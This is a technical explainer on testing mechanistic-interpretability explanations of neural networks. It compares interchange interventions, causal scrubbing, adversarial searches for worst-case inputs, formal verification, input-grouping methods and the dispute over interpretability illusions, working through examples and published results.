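|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | Tim |
| Source | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | Ann |

They ran the model on both prompts and, at a chosen layer, copied its whole internal state at the last token from the source run to the base run. Without the swap, the answer is "tea". With it, the answer should become "jam" if the copied state holds the position "second", "ale" if it holds "Ann", and "pie" if it holds a pointer to "pie". Because the swap copied the entire state, the result did not depend on a learned rotation.

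With 20 clauses, the positional account predicted the answers well at the two ends of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's behaviour. Many of the other answers came from clauses near the predicted one, as if the model represented position only roughly. The earlier tests had little chance of exposing this, because a list of two clauses has no middle and a list of three has only one middle clause.

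The other two mechanisms made up for the vague position, and which one mattered more depended on the word order. A language model reads from left to right, so the state at each word can only contain information about that word and earlier ones. In "Tim loves tea", the state at "tea" can record that tea is linked to Tim, and the model can use that record to answer a question about Tim. The state at "Tim" can't record anything about tea, which comes later, so the model needs another way to answer a question about who loves tea. The reflexive mechanism was stronger for those questions.

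In the original pairs, copying a pointer to "pie" and copying the answer "pie" have the same effect, so the result can't show which one the swap copied. A second test therefore used a source whose answer, "cod", appeared nowhere in the base, so a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to point to. In the chosen layer, the swap did not make the model answer "cod", which suggests that it copied a pointer. One layer later, the same swap did produce "cod", so the model could give an answer that was missing from the text.

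They then combined the three mechanisms in one high-level model, which gives each clause $i$ a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

The first term is a bell curve centred on the stored position $i_P$, whose width $\sigma$ is greatest for middle positions. The other two terms raise the scores of the clauses picked out by the lexical and reflexive mechanisms, $i_L$ and $i_R$. The researchers learned the weights from 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of the three positions. They set aside 15% of the combinations for testing.

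The scores below measure how similar the predicted probabilities are to Gemma-2-2B's, where 1 means identical. Each score is an average over three places where the answer can appear within its clause.

| High-level model | Similarity |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, with an exact position instead of a bell curve | 0.85 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every clause | 0.50 |
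| Exact position only (the earlier account) | 0.44 |

The earlier account did worse than assuming that every clause is equally likely, because it puts all the probability on one clause and none on the neighbouring clause, which the model sometimes selects.

The combined model is a large improvement, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues averaged the network's probabilities over the 150 swaps for each combination before comparing them with the model's predictions, so 0.95 does not mean that it predicts 95% of individual answers. The test combinations also came from the same task and used the same list length as the fitting data. The general pattern is better supported, since it appeared in nine networks with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

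The researchers also put filler sentences without any names between the clauses. The pattern held even when the filler made the text ten times longer. But with 10,000 tokens of filler, the model had almost no positional information about the first half of the list, apart from the first clause, and the lexical mechanism was weaker too. Anyone who wanted to use the combined model on long documents would need to test it on them first.

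### Testing what the explanation leaves out

Every explanation also implies that the rest of the network's activity doesn't matter. An interchange intervention is a poor test of this, because it leaves everything outside the aligned part as it was on the base input. The intervention can succeed even if the network relies heavily on parts the explanation leaves out.

In *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, the researcher tests an explanation by replacing as much of the network's activity as the explanation allows with values from other inputs, then checking whether performance stays the same.

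Suppose a network receives three numbers and answers "yes" if either the first or the second is above 3. According to the explanation, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the results. A fourth part, C, is active but has no bearing on the answer, and neither does the third number. For the input (5, 6, 7), one round of resampling could go as follows:

1. Replace A's activity with its activity on (8, 0, 4). This is allowed because 5 and 8 are both above 3.
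2. Replace B's activity with its activity on (1, 9, 2). The input (8, 0, 4) would not do here, because its second number is not above 3.
3. Replace C's activity with its activity on any input at all, such as (0, 2, 6).
4. Let D combine the three. If the explanation is right, the answer is still "yes".

The full method also works further back through the network. For example, only the first number should matter to A, so the second and third numbers that feed into A can also come from random inputs.

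For an interchange intervention on the same network, the researcher might choose the base input (5, 0, 7) and the source input (1, 6, 4). Copying A from the source should change the answer from "yes" to "no", because neither check would then pass.

| | Interchange intervention | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the swapped variable | Usually differs from the base | Always stays the same |
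| Parts outside the explanation | Keep their values from the base | Take values from random inputs |
| Expected result | The answer that the algorithm predicts | The same performance as before |
| Main claim tested | The variable has the stated effect | Nothing else matters |

Each test catches some problems that the other misses. For example, if every detail of the input matters according to an explanation, causal scrubbing has nothing to replace, so the explanation passes automatically.

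Redwood Research used the method to test an explanation of a small network that checks whether parentheses are balanced. It scored each version of the explanation on a scale where 100% is the network's normal performance and 0% is its performance with the correct answers shuffled. Two partial versions scored 88% and 84%, but the complete version scored 72%. A more detailed explanation permits more replacements, which makes the test harder. The test of the complete version combined activity from up to 51 inputs at once.

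The second case was induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" after the next "A". The usual simple explanation recovered 35% of a small model's performance. After the researchers revised it to include more sources of information, it recovered 86%.

Causal scrubbing also depends on having the right edge cases in the data. If two features always occur together, it can't show which one the network uses. It can also overrate an incomplete explanation. A network may have one part that applies a rule of thumb and another that weakens the rule's effect where it doesn't hold. If the data contains only inputs where the rule holds, the second part only hurts performance, so an explanation that leaves it out gets a better score.

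Few researchers have adopted the method. Buck Shlegeris, one of its authors, thinks this is partly because it makes explanations look bad, which he considers accurate. He concluded that faithful explanations are probably out of reach for anything beyond toy networks, and his group stopped working on interpretability. Others have used the method with more success, mainly on very small networks. One of the authors also admitted confusion about what the percentages mean, so they are better used to compare versions of an explanation than as a threshold for accepting one.

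### Searching for the worst inputs

Researchers can write hard pairs only for the problems they think of. To find other problems, they can run a very large number of pairs and study the ones on which the explanation does worst.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, did this for three published circuits. One was the circuit for the mango task. The second predicts the next parameter name in the description of a Python function, and the third completes a range of years with a later year. They combined 1,000 inputs with 1,000 replacement inputs to get a million pairs for each circuit. For each pair, they gave everything outside the circuit the values from the replacement input, then measured how far the output probabilities were from the full network's. Their measure, the KL divergence, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

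They also ran a less demanding version with matched pairs of inputs that were alike in most respects. In the mango task, for example, both sentences had the same object and place.

| Circuit | Average, any pair | Worst, any pair | Average, matched pair | Worst, matched pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mango task | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Parameter names | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Years | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

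With matched pairs, the mango circuit did fairly well on average, but its worst result was about 15 times the average. The inputs responsible look ordinary. In one, Steven gives a kiss to someone at a hospital where he and Alicia have been having fun. The full network continues with "Alicia", but the circuit continues with "Steven".

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that kisses and necklaces came up often in the worst cases. They suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the network outside the circuit. This is plausible but far from established, since the dataset has only eight objects and the very worst pair involved a basketball. The pattern for parameter names was clearer. Seven of the ten worst pairs used the same replacement input, and the circuit often predicted its parameter "file", which did not appear in the original input.

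The years circuit shows that a bad score doesn't always mean a wrong answer. It scored worst on pairs that combined a very late year, such as 1694, with a very early one, such as 1601. Only a few two-digit endings are later than 94, while almost all are later than 01, so some difference was to be expected. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit's most likely answer was the same as the network's. It helps to decide before testing whether different probabilities count as a failure or only a different answer does.

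A random search may miss the worst pair, but it can put an upper bound on how common bad pairs are. With 1,049 independent pairs, a researcher can be 95% sure that at least 99% of all pairs score no worse than the sample's 99.5th percentile. Covering 99.9% of pairs with 99.9% confidence takes about 31,000 pairs.

More recent work replaces sampling with proof. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) studied circuits in small image classifiers. They used a verifier, a program that proves facts about neural networks, to check whether the circuit and the full network, given the same input, produced outputs within a set distance of each other. The proof had to cover every slightly altered version of some given images.

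| Dataset | Circuits from sampling that held throughout | Time per circuit, sampling | Time per circuit, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.5% | 0.2 seconds | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 0.3 seconds | 10 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

When Hadad and colleagues used the verifier while searching for circuits, every circuit they found held for all the inputs being verified, and the circuits were only slightly larger than before. The earlier failures therefore came largely from how the circuits had been chosen. The method can't yet handle large language models, and its guarantees cover only small changes to images the researcher already has.

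Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied similar tools to language models with up to about 2 billion parameters. They studied replacement networks, which researchers train to imitate part of a model using features that people can label. Replacing a single word with a synonym often changed many of the 20 most active features. The average overlap between the features before and after ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, depending on the model and the type of replacement network. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the average overlap fell to between 0.13 and 0.54.

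An attack that finds a bad input sets a lower limit on how fragile the explanation is, and a proof sets an upper limit. These limits are still far apart. Even after retraining one replacement network to be more stable, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features.

### When the worst case lies outside the claim

Someone whose explanation fails on a hard pair can sometimes fairly reply that it was never meant to cover such inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks a circuit for closing quotation marks, in a modified network about the size of GPT-2, on a declared set of 1,280 prompts. Its claim covers only those prompts, so a failure elsewhere would not contradict it.

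The reply that an explanation was never meant to cover certain inputs is weaker when success on those inputs would have counted in its favour. The matched pairs from uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used the original template and its names, objects and places. A kiss was one of the eight objects in the dataset, so it is hard to argue that the circuit was never meant to cover kisses.

Their unmatched pairs are more debatable, because the researchers who found the circuits had tested them only on matched pairs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso answer that the explanation of the mango task doesn't mention the object or the place, so replacing them should make no difference. This is a fair argument against the explanation as stated. A defender could still make a narrower claim, that the circuit chooses between the names once the rest of the network has processed the object and the place.

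The sentences with repeated names fall in between. Wang and colleagues found their circuit on sentences in which only one name is repeated, which didn't justify assuming that it would extend to others. But "discard any name that appears twice" is a general rule, and it implies a definite prediction about the new sentences. GPT-2 Small did not behave as predicted, so the rule can't be its general method. The rule could still accurately describe what the model does on the original sentences, although the new result makes that less likely.

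Paraphrasing an input sometimes changes the network's output. GPT-2 changed its predicted next word on 21% of the one-word paraphrases that Ladner and Althoff tested. An accurate explanation should change too in those cases, so the change doesn't show that the explanation is wrong.

The researcher can write down the explanation's scope before running the hard pairs, so that "out of scope" doesn't become an excuse for failures. A reader should be able to tell from the prompt alone whether an input is covered, as with "sentences with two names, one of which appears twice". A scope such as "inputs on which the model uses this mechanism" makes the explanation almost impossible to refute, because any failure can be attributed to a different mechanism. The researcher should also report what share of realistic inputs the scope covers, since an explanation that holds for 1,280 prompts may be exactly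 right but help little in predicting what the network will do next.

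## Finding where the explanation fails and revising it

If the inputs on which an explanation fails share a feature, that feature may show where the explanation stops holding or which variable the high-level model lacks. A researcher can look for the pattern by hand, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did for failures in the middle of a list. Several methods now search for it automatically.

### Grouping inputs by whether their swaps succeed

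*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) studies a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. "They are holding flowers" implies "they are holding plants", but adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of the implication. The proposed algorithm computes the relation between the two words that differ, stores it, and reverses it if the sentences contain "not".

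The researchers swapped one part of the model's internal state between every pair of 2,678 examples, about 7 million swaps in all. They then looked for sets of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer. The four largest they found had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If the swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of sets with more than 20 examples would have been below 10⁻⁸, so chance does not explain these four. Together they covered at most 9% of the data.

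This search is strict, because one failed swap is enough to keep two examples out of the same set. Li and colleagues relax it in a four-step method:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Fit an alignment, either with DAS or by copying a whole internal state. The remaining steps are most useful when its IIA is well above chance and well below 1.
3. Swap between every pair of inputs in both directions, and link two inputs if both swaps give the predicted output. Then search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.
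4. Train a classifier to predict which group an input belongs to, and apply it to new inputs.

No known fast method always finds the largest group, so the search in step 3 is approximate. It builds a group from each of the ten inputs with the most links, repeatedly adding the input that keeps the share of linked pairs highest, until any addition would push that share below 98%. It keeps the largest of these groups, removes its inputs, and searches the rest again. The inputs left at the end form a final group.

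Explanations with several variables are harder to diagnose this way, because a pair is linked only if the swaps succeed in both directions for every variable. If each swap independently had a 95% chance of success, about 90% of pairs would be linked under an explanation with one variable, but only 74% under an explanation with three. Li and colleagues mostly tested explanations with a single variable.

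### Finding the missing variables in a logic formula

Their clearest case is a small logic task. GPT-2 Small receives six symbols and has to output the truth value of

$$y = (o_1 \text{ and } o_2) \text{ or } o_3$$

o₁ is true if the third and fifth symbols differ, o₂ is true if the first and sixth differ, and o₃ is true if the second and fourth are the same. The trained network was right 99.7% of the time.

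The researchers deliberately began with a poor explanation whose only variable was the output, y. DAS found a near-perfect alignment for y at the end of the prompt, where the network must have computed its answer. It also found a partial alignment at an earlier point, with an IIA of about 0.78.

A short calculation, which is not in their paper, suggests what that earlier place contains. Suppose it holds only o₃, and the three variables are independent and each true half the time. The swap then copies o₃ from the source and keeps the base's value of "o₁ and o₂". But according to the explanation, the place holds y, so the swap should produce the source's output.

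If the source's o₃ is true, the prediction and the network's output are both True, so the swap succeeds. This covers half of all pairs. If the source's o₃ is false, the swap succeeds only when the base and the source agree on "o₁ and o₂". That expression is true for a quarter of inputs, so two random inputs agree on it with probability 1/16 + 9/16 = 10/16. The expected IIA is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{10}{16} = \frac{13}{16} \approx 81\%$$

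The same reasoning gives the expected score for other possible contents:

| What the place holds | Expected IIA as a supposed carrier of y |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 53% |
| o₁ only | 56% |
| "o₁ and o₂" only | 63% |
| o₃ only | 81% |
| y itself | 100% |

The reported 0.78 is closest to the score for o₃, and a slightly imperfect alignment could account for the gap. But a place that held y unreliably could also score 0.78. Checking which pairs fail would help distinguish the two cases. An unreliable copy of y would fail occasionally on many kinds of pairs. A place that held only o₃ would succeed on 13/16 of the pairs and fail on all of the other 3/16, where the source has o₃ false and the two inputs differ on "o₁ and o₂".

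The calculation also predicts the groups. If the place holds only o₃, two inputs are linked when they agree on "o₁ and o₂", or when o₃ is true in both. The largest fully linked group therefore consists of the three quarters of inputs on which "o₁ and o₂" is false, and the remaining quarter forms a second group. This matches the results of Li and colleagues, who found that "o₁ and o₂" was false throughout one group and true throughout the other, and that swaps between the groups often failed.

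They took this as a sign that the explanation needed a separate variable for "o₁ and o₂", which they called o₄. DAS found a near-perfect alignment for o₄ at one place and a partial alignment at an earlier one. When they grouped the inputs by their swaps at the earlier place, o₁ was always false in one group, so they split o₄ into o₁ and o₂. A direct search for o₁ led to the same place. They had started from the output alone, and after two rounds they had recovered the full hierarchy, in which o₁ and o₂ give o₄, and o₄ and o₃ give y.

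The result also distinguishes the network's formula from a logically equivalent one, y = (o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃), which doesn't require computing o₄. Suppose the base has o₁ and o₂ true and o₃ false, and the source has o₁ false and the other two true. Both brackets in the second formula are true for both inputs, so swapping either or both leaves the output True. But o₄ is true for the base and false for the source, so swapping it should change the output to False. The near-perfect alignment for o₄ therefore supports the first formula. Searching for "o₁ or o₃" and "o₂ or o₃" as well would have made the comparison stronger, but the published searches cover only the variables of the first formula.

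The recovery was easier than it would be in practice because the researchers had written the formula themselves and could recognize "o₁ and o₂" when they looked at a group. The method only divides the inputs into groups, so a person still has to work out what the members of a group have in common.

### Positions in a list and languages of cities

Li and colleagues then applied the method to two tasks with pretrained language models. One was the list task, in which a model must find a name in a series of similar clauses. They tested the positional account with lists of ten clauses on Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which answered over 98% of the questions correctly. They swapped the whole internal state at the last token between all pairs of 512 prompts, for a total of 261,632 swaps.

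Only 24% of the pairs were linked. The well-explained group contained mostly questions about the first three clauses and the last one, and the leftover group contained mostly questions about the fourth to the ninth. The method found the weakness in the middle of the list without anyone plotting the scores by position.

They tried two classifiers on new prompts. One used only the clause's position, and the other used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an internal state as a short list of active features.

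| Classifier's information | IIA within the selected inputs | Pairs linked |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the clause | 90% | 81% |
| Internal features | 98% | 97% |

The more accurate classifier uses features that are available only after running the network. It therefore suits a monitor that decides whether to trust the explanation on each input, but it is less suitable for stating the explanation's scope in advance. Both classifiers should also be judged by the share of inputs they select, since a classifier can raise its IIA by selecting fewer.

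The other task used cities from *RAVEL* and the language people speak in them. Li and colleagues took layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B and fitted the version of DAS that also learns to leave other attributes unchanged. Its held-out IIA for language was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were linked. The linked pairs fell into groups with an IIA of around 98%, including one almost entirely of English-speaking cities and another almost entirely of Spanish-speaking ones. A classifier using internal features assigned new cities to the groups with 90% accuracy.

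The 98% is much weaker evidence than it looks. If the base and the source are both English-speaking cities, the answer should be "English" before and after the swap, so a swap that did nothing would succeed. It would link every pair of cities that share a language. If a quarter of the cities were English-speaking and a fifth Spanish-speaking, those two languages alone would account for about 10% of all pairs.

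Li and colleagues conclude that the alignment separates a few large languages but not the rest. The scores are equally consistent with an alignment that barely affects the language. Training could produce such an alignment because a weak swap leaves other attributes alone. A researcher could distinguish these two possibilities by checking how often swaps between English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities change the answer.

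Geiger and colleagues used a partial safeguard against this problem in 2021. They counted a fully linked group only if it contained at least one swap that should change the answer. A group of only English-speaking cities would fail that test, as would the logic task's smaller group, where "o₁ and o₂" is always true and so the output is always True. The list group would pass, since about three quarters of its pairs involve questions about different clauses if its four positions are equally common. Reporting the IIA on all answer-changing swaps within each group is more informative, because requiring only one such swap is a weak requirement.

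### Using different explanations for different inputs

Inputs that one explanation fails to cover may fit another. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) build a high-level model that uses different variables for different inputs. For a network that adds x, y and z, such a model might use x + y as an intermediate variable when x is at most 3, and y + z when x is between 4 and 6. For larger x, it might include only the total, leaving open how the network computes it.

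That last part is what they call the trivial model. It fits any network that gets the right answers, because it makes no claim about the steps in between. They define the strength of a combined explanation as the share of inputs that it does not leave to the trivial model:

$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs assigned to the trivial model}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

Stronger explanations are usually less faithful, as measured by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but no strength. Assigning every input to one detailed algorithm gives full strength, but faithfulness drops because the explanation then covers all the inputs on which that algorithm fails.

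To find the best compromise, the researcher sets a minimum IIA, such as 0.95. For each candidate algorithm, they then look for the largest set of inputs where IIA on swaps within the set stays above the minimum. They assign the largest of these sets to its algorithm and repeat the search with the other algorithms on the remaining inputs. When they can't assign any more inputs this way, they assign the rest to the trivial model.

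Pîslar and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small, which they had trained to add three numbers, x, y and z, each from 1 to 10. Using DAS, they found that the early layers kept the three numbers separate and that the last layer held only the total. In the layers between, no partial sum fitted well on all 1,000 possible inputs, although x + y fitted better than x + z or y + z. At layer 7, combinations of algorithms covered more inputs than any single algorithm when the minimum IIA was 0.9 or higher, but not when it was 0.8.

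They also trained the network to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. When the required IIA was 100%, no single algorithm they compared covered more than about half of the inputs, but one combination of algorithms covered 75% and another covered 88%. Again, a minimum IIA of 80% was lenient enough for every algorithm to cover all the inputs.

These percentages are shares of inputs, but an explanation is tested on pairs of inputs, a base and a source. When the two belong to different algorithms, the source has no value for the variable that the base needs, so the combined model makes no useful prediction. For this reason, the scoring uses only pairs within a group. A single group with half of the 64 inputs contains about 25% of all pairs of different inputs. Two groups of 24 cover 75% of the inputs but contain only about 27% of the pairs. Researchers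 should therefore report the share of pairs covered as well as the strength.

The combined model that Gur-Arieh and colleagues built for the list task adapts this idea, but avoids the gaps between groups because every mechanism contributes to every answer. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) followed both studies in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*. In one of their examples, a technician uses "they", and the text then mentions a customer who uses "she". To choose a pronoun for the technician, the model might retrieve the technician's own pronoun, repeat the latest one, or follow a stereotype and answer "he".

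No single mechanism was enough, but a weighted combination accounted for 91% to 99.5% of the behaviour of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The high figure calls for caution because the researchers compared only the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they", and in this example each of those answers agrees with one of the mechanisms. The combination adds something only by predicting which mechanism will determine the answer. The alignments for the technician's own pronoun and for the stereotype also scored similarly on each other's test data, so a good combined fit doesn't show that the model has three separate mechanisms.

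### Whether exclusion can rescue any explanation

Under all of these methods, any explanation can get a perfect score if its defender may discard the inputs on which it fails. In the extreme case, each input is its own group and can only be swapped with itself, which changes nothing. The group of English-speaking cities comes close to this extreme.

Part of the high score also comes from the search itself. Li and colleagues accept a group only if at least 98% of its pairs are linked, and a link means both swaps succeeded. The IIA inside a group therefore can't be lower than 98% on the inputs used to build it. The 98% reported for the cities is roughly the minimum the search allows. The classifier's 98% for the lists is a real finding, because the classifier chose those prompts without seeing their swap results.

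The size of a group is some evidence against pure chance. *Dense Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (Balister, Bollobás and colleagues, 2018) derives a formula for the largest dense group to expect when links are random. With 512 inputs, 24% of pairs linked and a required density of 98%, the largest expected group has about eight inputs. If the ten positions in the list task were equally common, the four well-explained positions would include about 205 inputs, far too many to be a coincidence. But the formula assumes independent links, and a swap with no effect can also produce very large groups. A better baseline would be to rerun the whole search with a swap that does nothing, and again on a network with random weights.

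There is also direct evidence that some splits are justified. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote several versions of each of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. They searched for a circuit on each version and tested it on the others. Both circuits worked on both versions in 43 of 136 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. So a model can use partly different mechanisms for questions that people would regard as the same task, and it would be a mistake to insist on one explanation for all of them.

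Averaging over all inputs can hide such differences. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with a list task, the search returned a single circuit that recovered 92% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's performance on addition and 70% on the list task. The circuit found on addition alone scored below zero on the list task. The mixed circuit contained parts of both mechanisms, but its good scores did not show this.

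Rai and colleagues group inputs by which connections in the network matter most for each one. They do this before testing any explanation, so they can't tailor the groups to an explanation's failures. They still treat the groups only as hypotheses and check whether the circuits from different groups behave differently.

Groups built from successful swaps need a stricter check, since the search has already seen the results that it is supposed to explain. A list of inputs that happened to work implies nothing about the next input. A rule such as "the first three clauses and the last" does, and it can be wrong. Testing it takes five steps:

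1. Write down the rule, or freeze the classifier, before collecting new inputs.
2. Use the rule to sort the new inputs into those that the explanation should cover and those that it shouldn't.
3. Run swaps inside the covered group, outside it and between the two.
4. Report the IIA for each, with a separate score for swaps that should change the answer.
5. Report the share of new inputs that the rule covers.

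If scores outside the group are as high as those inside, the rule doesn't mark a real boundary. If the score inside falls on new inputs, the rule was partly fitted to the original sample.

The new inputs also have to differ from the original ones in ways that test the explanation. Li and colleagues tested their list classifiers on new prompts, but all of them used the same 20 names, 20 containers and 20 liquids, in the same sentence pattern. Longer lists would be a harder test. With 20 clauses, "the first three and the last" might still describe the boundary, or the well-explained part might grow with the list. Researchers have to specify which in the rule before they can test it.

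Even a rule that passes its tests may keep the wrong explanation. In the logic task, the claim "this place holds the output whenever 'o₁ and o₂' is false" would pass every test on the inputs it covers, because the output equals o₃ on all of them, but it names the wrong variable. The claim "this place holds o₃" makes the same predictions on those inputs and also predicts the results on the inputs the narrower claim excludes. The excluded inputs are therefore the best test of a revision. If a new high-level model predicts them without losing accuracy on the others, the researcher no longer needs the exclusion.

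## Checking that the intervention does not create the effect it measures

A swap can put the network into an internal state that no input produces. In the leaky "and" network, such a state exposed a real flaw in the explanation. But it can also make a false explanation look right by activating a pathway that is inactive when the network runs normally.

Interventions that swap coordinates between states can hardly avoid creating unnatural ones. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that coordinate swaps always produce natural states only if every value of each coordinate occurs with every combination of the others. Real networks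 are unlikely to meet that condition, so the researcher has to check whether the unnatural part of the state caused the result.

### A direction that does nothing, joined to one that never moves

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show the problem in a network that takes a number x, stores three numbers and outputs x again:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x) \qquad\quad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

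The first number, h₁, varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so they call it disconnected. The second, h₂, would have a large effect on the output, but it is 0 for every input, so they call it dormant. Only h₃ carries x to the output. Swapping h₃ from a source with x = 5 into a base with x = 1 gives the state (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5.

Now suppose that a search proposes a different home for x, the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂.

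1. The base state is (1, 0, 1) and the source state is (5, 0, 5), so they differ by (4, 0, 4).
2. The part of this difference that lies along the proposed direction is (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding it to the base gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The same thing happens for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100%. Yet h₃ still has the base's value, 1. The other 4 came through h₂, which plays no part in any normal run. The swap changed h₂ by an amount that depends on the difference in h₁ between the two inputs.

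A search by gradient descent is likely to find such a mixture. If a direction has weight a on the disconnected part and b on the dormant part, with a² + b² = 1, the swap moves the dormant part by ab times the difference between the inputs. The movement is largest when the two weights are equal.

Large networks have many disconnected directions. Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward block, or MLP, which expands the internal state, transforms it and then shrinks it. In GPT-2 Small, the shrinking step turns 3,072 numbers into 768. Those 3,072 numbers can therefore vary along at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total, without affecting anything later.

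Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the mango task. They used DAS to find one direction for the order of the names in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work on the circuit had found unimportant. They found another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then swapped each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, each swap removed. A value above 100% means that after the swap the model on average prefers the wrong name.

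| Part swapped | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the corresponding part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing everything in the MLP slightly strengthened the right answer, while replacing a single direction inside it removed almost half of the preference. In their main test, shown in the third row, they split the direction into a part that the next weights multiply to zero and a remainder, then swapped along the remainder alone. This removed about 70% of the effect in the MLP. Most of the effect survived in the residual stream, so they regard that direction as faithful.

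### The reply, and what remains in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, object to the word "illusion" and argue that the test also rejects good directions. Their example is h₃ in the small network, where the output weights are (0, 2, 1) and the part of h₃ along them is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with that vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the one faithful direction keeps 20% of its effect.

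This result depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues define their test as a swap along the remainder's line, which means rescaling the remainder to length 1. This rescaling removes the loss completely, because the state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5. Wu and colleagues say instead that rescaling would make the loss larger.

The false direction then passes too. The network has a single output, so its weights respond to only one direction, and what remains of any other direction lies along that one. Without rescaling, the false direction keeps 40% of its effect and h₃ keeps 20%, although h₃ should keep more. The small network is therefore a good illustration of the problem but useless for judging the test. In GPT-2 Small, the weights after the MLP can respond to up to 768 directions, so the test has more information for distinguishing a false direction from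 a true one.

The two groups also disagree about how to read the MLP result. Wu and colleagues point out that the swap flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, and would call that a failure to find anything. They add that a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would also count as removing half of the preference. That is true, but GPT-2 Small normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that preference leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1, which is a real change even though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues argue that several parts of a network often contribute to the same task, so three effects of this size would together flip the answer.

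Their second experiment is weaker. They looked for the same phenomenon in how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, but fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts. As Wu and colleagues say, such a direction only has to make the model repeat the source's answer, and there are no held-out facts to test it on.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the mango experiment, they got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. So the two groups agree on where the model represents the order of the names, and a researcher who demanded a high IIA would not have chosen the MLP. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the original paper.

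Researchers have not settled whether a swap that depends on disconnected directions can reveal something real. The small network can also be read as computing x as x − x + x, where two copies of x normally cancel and the swap changes one of them. Rotating the three stored numbers even makes the false direction and h₃ exchange roles. Wu and colleagues regard such hidden copies as facts about the network that a good method should find. Makelov and colleagues consider them implausible in a language model, because nearly every MLP between two communicating parts would need its own pair of cancelling copies. Their argument seems stronger if the goal is to learn what the network does in ordinary use, where the cancelling copies contribute nothing.

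### How far swaps move the internal state

Grant and colleagues measured how much three common interventions change internal states: adding the average difference between two groups of states, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and swapping with DAS in the price task. They used the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that the points in one cloud must move to form the other. For all three, the altered states were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other.

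They don't conclude that the three methods are wrong, because some of this movement is harmless. Changes along disconnected directions can't affect the output, and other changes don't cross any boundary that would alter the network's behavior. Suppose a network uses only the sign of a number that is about 1 for short words and about 3 for long ones. Swapping the 1 into a run on a long word creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the sign is still positive, so the network behaves as before.

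The harmful cases involve units that are silent on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues constructed a network with three units, each of which outputs 0 when its sum is negative:

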